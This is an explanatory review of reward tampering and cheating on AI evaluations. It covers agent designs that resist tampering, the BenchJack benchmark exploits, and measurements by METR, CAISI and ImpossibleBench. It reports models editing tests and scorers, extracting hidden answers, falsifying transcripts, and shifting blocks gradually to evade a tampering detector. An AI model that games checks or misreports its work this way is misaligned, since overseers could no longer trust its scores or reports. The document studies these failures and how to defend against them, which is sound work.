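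Everitt and colleagues assume that the data the user provides affect the environment only through the agent's actions, carry no information about how the environment changes, and do not enter the reward directly. Under these assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward. This is usually welcome, but it could also lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

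A more practical difficulty is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's data relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as noise.

A counterfactual agent avoids this problem by working out which reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, then maximising that function in the real world. Suppose the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can infer that this policy would have led to the diamond-collecting weights, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy. Under the same three assumptions as before, the only reason it could have to influence the real reward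 function is to learn more about the hypothetical one.

The drawback is that the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. For example, if the agent breaks a vase and the user objects, the agent may disregard the objection because it wouldn't have broken the vase if it had stood next to the user instead.

The table assumes one rock and one diamond within reach.

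| Agent | Behavior in the grid | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both weights to +1, collects both objects | 0 |
| Current function, plans for changes | Avoids the user, collects the rock | −1 |
| Current function, ignores changes | Passes the user, collects the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Goes to the user first, collects the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the user's correction, collects the diamond | 1 |

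The last two designs can take a lot of computing power. Everitt and colleagues also suggest a combined design in which the agent learns what the user wants but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch it off without the agent resisting.

### Keeping the inputs honest

All of these agents could still tamper with the information that goes into the reward function. In another version of the grid, the weights are fixed and correct, but the agent and the reward function both rely on a view of only four cells to the agent's upper right. Two special tiles add fake objects to this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent can fill all four cells of the view with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward.

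In principle, a reward function that reads the full history of actions and observations can prevent this, because the history includes every move the agent has made. If a fixed policy reliably completes the task, the function can give reward only when the agent follows that policy, which in this grid means moving one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who could write it would find it easier to program the moves directly. Such a function also can't prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced it, the original no longer determines the reward.

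The other remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it covers the lens, and it can clear its view later. A model trained to predict future observations therefore predicts better if it keeps track of where the diamonds really are.

Basing reward on an agent's beliefs makes the model that produces them a new target for tampering. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). After the update, a reward function that takes these numbers as input would encourage the opposite behavior. An agent designed to plan for such changes may try to preserve its model, while one designed to ignore them has no incentive to influence it, as long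 as the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

Basing reward on the agent's beliefs solves the problem of false inputs only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. An airline agent that never sees the refunds table would have no reliable belief about whether a refund was issued.

None of these designs fixes a reward that measures the wrong thing, as with the drone with the flat battery. The analysis also concerns what an ideal planner would gain. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

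### When any reward might be wrong

An agent that treats rewards as evidence still has to decide which ones to believe. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied this using a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. This is an ordinary decision process with an added function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes:

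observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward of 1. Suppose the robot also sees a reward of 0.6 for baking cakes. Two quite different worlds fit these observations.

| | Observed in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
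| Baking cakes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In world A the shower reading is wrong, and in world B the cake reading is wrong. A robot that always bakes does as well as possible in A but loses 0.6 per step in B. A robot that always showers loses 0.6 per step in A. A robot that splits its time equally loses 0.3 per step in either world, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

The paper proves more generally that, if the true rewards and the corruption can take any form, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same.

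Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't necessarily help. An agent that knows at most two states are corrupt can still settle permanently on a state with almost no true reward. This can happen even if the agent tries to maximise the true reward, because it relies on the same misleading evidence as an ordinary reward-seeker.

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. To fix this, Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward in another. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, a person could tell it that standing in the shower is worthless.

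Let q be the largest number of states in which the feedback could be corrupt. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets feedback about it either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority must be right. When q is 1, three reports are enough. Two are enough only if they agree, because otherwise the agent can't tell which one is right.

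Decoupling protects against errors that depend on where the agent is, such as those from a wet sensor. It protects much less against a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere, because a majority vote would confirm the mistake.

### Feedback on actions the agent didn't take

Testing such designs requires an environment in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) provides one in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward, and the agent can push or carry the blocks, so it has no protected reward channel. The environment separately records the true reward as a hidden performance function for evaluation.

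In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first. An ordinary reward-seeking agent ignores the apples, goes straight to the blocks and carries them to new positions.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a remedy in which a supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore maximise approval for its current action without planning ahead. This removes the benefit of taking a preparatory step now, such as walking across the room, in order to tamper later.

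The second part is the decoupling. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the score for the action it asked about. Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount to every score:

observed approval = δ(s, k) + c,

where δ(s, k) is the true approval for action k in state s. The offset c depends on the state the agent has reached, but not on which action it asked about.

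Suppose picking an apple deserves an approval of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but pushing adds 10 to any score the agent receives. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes sees 1 for picking and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose a decoupled agent chooses each action half the time.

- When it asks about picking, it sees 1 or 11, an average of 6.
- When it asks about pushing, it sees 0 or 10, an average of 5.

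Picking is ahead by 1, as it should be. Tampering still inflates the scores, but it inflates them equally, so it no longer looks better than the alternative.

The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true reward. The "Protected reward" agent received the true reward directly instead of through the blocks. Policy gradients and Q-learning are two standard training methods.

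| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a protected reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate presumably came from bumping into them by accident. The better decoupled agent matched this rate.

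Most of the improvement over the standard agent came when Uesato and colleagues replaced reward with approval, before they added decoupling. That comparison favors approval, because the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task using the true rewards. A fairer test of decoupling compares agents with the same approval scores. In that test, decoupling cut tampering by 14 points in one case and 12 in the other. Without decoupling, the approval agents mostly gathered apples but picked up a block whenever they happened to come close to one.

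Penalizing detected tampering did not help. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead use such a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent.

Decoupling can fail when an action improves only its own score. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasive messages are good. Suppose pushing the block added 10 to the score only when the question was about pushing. If the agent began by pushing half the time, the average scores would be 1 for picking and 5 for pushing, and it would learn to push. If it began by pushing only 5% of the time, pushing would average 0.5 and training would still favor picking. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a low starting rate may protect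 agents, but haven't proved it. They also accept that their assumption about equal offsets is too strong for many real settings, including REALab.

Their results also show a limit of the diagrams. When they left a correction term out of decoupled Q-learning, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. A diagram starts from the agent's objective, but what an agent learns also depends on the details of the training algorithm.

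A later design, MONA, keeps the short planning horizon and the far-sighted approval. *MONA* (2025) argues that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn long strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, because they earn no extra approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes a test in a grid world where the agent can score twice by blocking a camera. The hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0.0% with MONA.

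That perfect result depended on an overseer who always approved of the right actions. Designers could save effort by computing approval from outcomes, but the more closely approval follows outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the agent could influence the outcome check, it would then have an incentive to tamper again.

### Language models that edit their evaluator

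The agents in REALab took millions of steps to learn to move the blocks, but a language model may already be able to identify what an evaluation script does. In Denison and colleagues' 2024 experiment, models rewrote their reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials.

*RewardHackingAgents* (2026) found a far higher rate of tampering when agents had to train machine-learning models and could edit the script that scored them. Two agents each worked on three tasks and were not told to cheat. In half of the episodes, they proposed or made a change to the evaluator or to how it reported the score. When they could edit the evaluator, 50% of runs ended with a compromised score, and the reported results were often substantially higher than the trusted ones. When the researchers locked the evaluator, no runs ended with a compromised score.

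The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different models and definitions, and editing a script may be a normal part of an engineering task. An average of exactly 50% over two agents could also mean that one tampered every time and the other never did. But locking the evaluator probably didn't remove the incentive to tamper. If every attempt on an open evaluator succeeded, the overall attempt rate implies that the agents tried about as often when the evaluator was locked.

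Tampering can also outlast the episode in which it happens. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that some agents revise their own harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and tests. Later versions inherit the changes, so one weakened test can inflate all their scores.

An agent can influence the reward process without seeking reward. When developers train a reward function on people's preferences between a model's answers, those answers help shape the function. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how this can reinforce an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand, if the bias tends to appear in the better answers. Raters choose the better answers, and the reward function also learns to favor the brand. This can happen even if the model doesn't know it is in training. A search for instrumental goals could miss this influence, but the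 diagram would show the path from the answers to the reward function.

Researchers have also asked whether learning to exploit rewards makes a model behave badly elsewhere. According to the forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found strong and consistent signs of this in 2025, in a model further trained on synthetic documents and then trained in the company's real coding environments. In the post's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, the model learned some exploits and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly.

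*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the harmful effect in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Misalignment increased both in models that learned of the exploits from a prompt and in models trained on synthetic documents, so the documents can't fully explain the disagreement. The models and environments also differed.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, training in environments that are harder to exploit reduced the effect. So did "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that doing so isn't disobedience. Trying to implant a similar belief through synthetic documents failed, even though the model's behavior in tests suggested that it had accepted the belief. Both remedies address what a model learns from exploiting a reward, but exploits still earn reward under inoculation prompting.

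### The paths from an action to a score

An evaluator can draw the same kind of diagram for a benchmark. For the refund on order 17, an agent's actions could reach the score by four paths:

- **Through the state:** the agent issues the refund, the database changes, the checker reads the database, and the score goes up.
- **Through the checker's inputs:** the agent creates a false record or redirects the query, and the checker reads that instead of the real refunds table.
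- **Through the checker itself:** the agent edits the program, the goal database or the stored result.
- **Through the report:** the agent announces a refund, and a customer or judge model who believes it gives a high score.

The evaluator wants to keep the path through the state because the customer gets the money only on that path. Removing it too would prevent tampering, but it would also make the score useless.

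Of the ways an agent can tamper with its reward, its own report is the easiest to leave open by mistake, because a judge that reads the agent's answer can be persuaded by it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator model answered questions about its solutions favorably. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training the model learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "yes", and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

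Sometimes the agent's message is part of the task, as when a customer asks how much each option would save. The message must then affect the score, but the evaluator can limit that effect to facts that a program compares with known values, as tau-bench does.

The designs in this section change what the agent maximises and leave the unwanted paths in place. A developer can make that change during training, but someone who runs a benchmark usually has to test other people's agents as they are. If such an agent has learned to pursue high scores, the evaluator can't redesign its objective and has to block the paths instead.

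## Keeping the check out of the agent's reach

A check without the errors described earlier still can't be trusted if the agent can interfere with it. An agent that never refunded order 17 could pass by editing the program that queries the refunds table, or by adding a row to that table without sending any money. If a customer asked how much an exchange would save, an agent could pass by copying the expected amount from the file that stores it. The evaluator therefore has to protect the checker, the expected answers and the state the checker reads.

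Keeping the check out of reach is much harder with a language model than with a gridworld learner that can only move in four directions. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that an agent able to run code can interact with its environment very flexibly, which gives it many chances to find unintended solutions.

### Full marks without solving a task

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well ten popular benchmarks resist interference. They built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent finds where the evaluator reads anything that a tested agent could control, checks those points for known kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it to see what it scores. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions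 available to a model in a normal test.

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena, the exploits got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, which has more varied types of tasks, the exploit passed less than 90% of them.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many benchmarks had each class as a main cause of the exploit. Four benchmarks are counted twice because they had two main causes.

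| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment or even a process | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs or parses something the agent wrote, which can contain code | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output manipulates a judge model | 0 |
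| Weak string matching | A few keywords are enough to pass | 1 |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The check tests something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The evaluator accepts a result that the agent could have influenced | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires | 0 |

SWE-bench Verified has the "untrusted output" flaw. Its evaluator restores the original test files, but then runs them alongside the agent's patch and accepts the results without checking them. The patch can include an extra file that changes those results.

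Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark, so the total is a poor measure of risk. A single flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens that each affect one task.

The same team also audited a different set of eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the exploits scored at or near 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The two audits' results shouldn't be added together or averaged, since GAIA isn't among BenchJack's ten benchmarks and OSWorld appears in both audits with different results. The OSWorld results probably differ because the later exploit was better.

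### What repairs achieved

Wang and colleagues had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then attacked the repaired versions and often found new ones. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Small patches can't fix every flaw. For example, if a benchmark runs the agent and the evaluator in the same process, its designers have to separate them.

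On the four more secure benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning BenchJack found no further exploits. The attacker and the repairer both used Claude Code, so a different attacker might find flaws they missed.

Neither audit shows that leading models got their published scores this way. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and was instructed to get a high score without doing the tasks. A model under test normally tries to do the task and may never look for a flaw.

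Wang and colleagues cite a real case, though. IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' histories. To find out how common this is, researchers have to examine what models do in ordinary runs.

### Cheating without being asked

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed scoring code or looked for the answers during its evaluations. METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. Wang and colleagues cite METR for a rate above 30% but leave out the HCAST rate.

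METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench than on the other task set because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it in the model's context. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and o3 ran with different agent software on each set.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of this. After o3 planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said its actions were what the user wanted.

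Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of METR's results for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. When the prompt told it to use only methods the designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. Each prompt had 20 runs, so the increase from 16 to 19 may well be chance. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

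METR's rates may be too low, because they count only the cheating it detected. It compared two detection methods on runs by an older Claude model. One flagged suspiciously high scores, and the other used a language model to read the transcripts. Together they found five cases, only two of which were caught by both methods.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found much lower rates in its own records. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and in 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed by looking up newer code in 0.1% of attempts and by disabling checks in 0.2%.

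These figures count only cheating that worked. CAISI reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model it tested tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. A low rate of successful cheating may therefore reflect how secure the benchmark is more than how rarely the model tries to cheat.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

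*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem of detection by using programming tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. It changes the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 4 for a certain input, the test in the "one-off" version requires 5 instead. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5.

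The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that obeys should score 0%. For the 349 tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that neither the original developers' fix nor an empty patch passed.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are self-contained programming problems. Zhong and colleagues also measured how the instructions affected the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks.

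| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

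The last two rows suggest that the original setup encouraged some of the cheating. Without the option to stop, an agent that correctly reported a faulty test still had to use up its remaining turns, while receiving repeated messages that its submission had failed. Adding the option reduced performance on the ordinary tasks only slightly, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

This may also explain why prompts worked so much better in *ImpossibleBench* than in METR's experiment. METR's added instructions mostly forbade cheating, whereas the strict *ImpossibleBench* prompt gave the model an alternative, which was to report the faulty test. The tasks were also very different, so this is only a possible explanation.

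The tasks behind GPT-5's 76% can't be passed honestly, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would cheat on ordinary programming tasks. A pass also doesn't prove that a model intended to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed the faulty test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

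### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can greatly change a headline result. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can keep running.

To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model a range of tasks and finds the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

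In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
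| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of about the same length. It passes two honestly, fails four honestly and passes the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 20% (2 of 10) if cheating counts as failure, 33% (2 of 6) if the evaluator leaves out the cheating attempts, and 60% (6 of 10) if cheating counts as success. The model's horizon is longer than these tasks under the last rule and shorter under the other two.

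Counting cheating as failure measures how much acceptable work the model delivers, but it can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets high scores by any means, which is weak evidence of its ability to write software.

Leaving out the cheating attempts is neutral only if the remaining attempts are representative. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. That's why the confidence interval is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

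METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. That judgment depends partly on OpenAI, which supplied the other scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions.

### Separating the agent from the checker

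Agents may also put a lot of effort into studying the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The most basic safeguard is to run the agent and the checker on separate machines. For order 17, the agent would have access to the shop's software but not to the machine holding the checking program and the goal database. Wang and colleagues found that strong isolation was one feature shared by the benchmarks that stayed secure after repairs.

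Separating the check from the agent can require extensive redesign if the benchmark originally ran them together. An agent is also hard to isolate completely when its task requires outside access. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed, and o3 used it to download newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. An evaluator can install the software in advance and turn off the connection, but this takes more preparation and makes the test less like ordinary programming.

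### Checking a copy of the final state

When the agent has finished, the evaluator can stop all the agent's programs, copy the final state to a clean machine and run the check there. This prevents the agent from changing anything during the check. The evaluator should also restore any test files from the originals. CAISI saw several models edit the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but none benefited because the scoring system undid the edits before grading.

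How much protecting the tests helps depends on how the agent cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by editing the tests, so write protection was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the output needed to pass it. That code is part of the submitted work, so restoring the tests doesn't remove it.

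A copy also preserves anything false that the agent wrote, such as a fake row in the refunds table. The shop could compare the table with the payment company's records, if the agent can't write to those either. Software is harder to check because the evaluator has to run the agent's code to test it. The evaluator should then use a separate program to decide whether the output is correct, instead of accepting a "pass" from the environment that ran the code.

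Nobody can copy a real kitchen in this way. Li and colleagues point out that every physical test of a robot takes time and can still give a wrong result.

### Withholding the tests

Hiding the tests from the agent reduced successful cheating in *ImpossibleBench* to almost zero. It also lowered performance on the original SWE-bench tasks, because agents use tests to find their mistakes. An evaluator could show the agent some tests and score it on others. The hidden tests must still follow from the task description, or correct work will fail them.

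Agents can also learn about hidden tests from feedback. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. The evaluator can allow fewer submissions or return less information after each one, but this also gives honest agents less help. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, while cheating on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

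Researchers who publish results should state how much of the checker the agent could see. Li and colleagues list this and the judge's error rate among the details that reports on physical tasks rarely include.

### Running agents that should fail

Before testing a real agent, the evaluator can run one that does nothing. Any task it passes needs review, like the airline tasks in tau-bench that an agent could pass with empty replies. This control takes very little effort, but it finds only tasks that an agent can pass without acting. It wouldn't find the SWE-bench flaw, because an agent has to submit a file to exploit it.

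Deliberately attacking a benchmark reveals more of its flaws. Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, which ends with adversarial tests to run before a benchmark is released. Going through the checklist by hand takes time for every new benchmark and revision. BenchJack automates this work, but a failed attack still doesn't prove that no exploit exists.

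After repairing a benchmark, the evaluator should also rerun some solutions known to be correct to confirm that they still pass, since a benchmark that rejects everything prevents exploits but is useless.

### Reading the transcripts

Some cheating will get past these measures, so evaluators also need to look at how agents got their scores. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three language models read each transcript, along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model flags possible cheating with a confidence rating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed the cases in which cheating had led to success.

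Automatic review misses a lot of cheating on complicated tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. A reviewer that catches half of all cheating and raises no false alarms would report a cheating rate of 5% when the real rate is 10%.

The transcripts may be unreliable. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Evaluators can compare transcripts with records from systems outside the agent's control, such as network logs, but this is slow for thousands of long runs.

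Developers also have to be careful how they respond to detected cheating, since penalising it in training can teach a model to hide it, as happened in REALab. METR suggests repairing the scoring code instead. It also says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Deciding in advance how to score cheating

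An evaluator who waits for the results before choosing a rule could report either 11 hours or 270 hours for the same model. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand what counts as cheating and whether to count it as a failure, exclude it or treat it some other way. Hamin and Edelman also recommend putting clear rules in the task prompt and agreeing on what agents may do in each benchmark. Otherwise one lab may allow internet searches that another treats as cheating.

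Some cases will still be hard to classify. On one METR task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from its environment, although the environment contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it might not be cheating. A rule also can't correct for undetected cheating, since those attempts count as ordinary successes. It helps to publish the results under the alternative rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and to report how many cases were detected.

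### When the agent can alter every sensor

All of these safeguards require something the agent can't change. Suppose the shop confirms refunds by checking its own table, the customer's confirmation email and a message from the payment company. If the agent can forge all three, their agreement doesn't show that the refund was made.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a language model could learn to recognise such cases. Each example in its datasets has several measurements, m₁ to m_k, and a true outcome, y. Every measurement indicates success in both real and fake positives, but y is true only in real positives.

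The detector can learn from two sets of examples:

- The trusted set contains simple cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements always match the truth.
- The untrusted set contains harder cases in which some measurements may be false, and the detector isn't told which.

For the shop, the trusted set could be simple refunds that staff had followed from start to finish.

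One of the four datasets consists of short programs about a diamond in a vault. A "robber" and a "protector" change the vault's contents, and three measurements then test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. A program can remove the diamond and still produce the right readings, for example by leaving an equally hard rock and altering the other two sensors. Of the untrusted training examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake ones, so one in five apparent successes is fake.

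The detector can't learn the difference from the trusted set alone. In that set, "the diamond is in the vault" and "all the sensors indicate a diamond" are always true or false together, so a detector could learn either rule and make no mistakes. The untrusted set contains cases where the two rules give different answers, but it has no correct labels. If the detector learns to predict the measurements, it will accept the fakes.

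A model that can predict the readings, including the false ones, may have some internal representation of how the tampering works, and Roger and colleagues hope a detector can use it. They scored each detector by its AUROC for telling real positives from fake ones. Their techniques did better than simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

The researchers built the tampering into the data themselves, but an agent that had learned to tamper might do it in ways that are harder to recognise. They also knew the true outcomes, so they could measure how often each detector was wrong. An evaluator can't do this if the agent controls all of its sensors. If the shop could confirm even a few of the difficult refunds with customers' banks, through a channel the agent can't reach, it could test the detector on those. Otherwise, it couldn't know how many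 fake refunds the detector had accepted.
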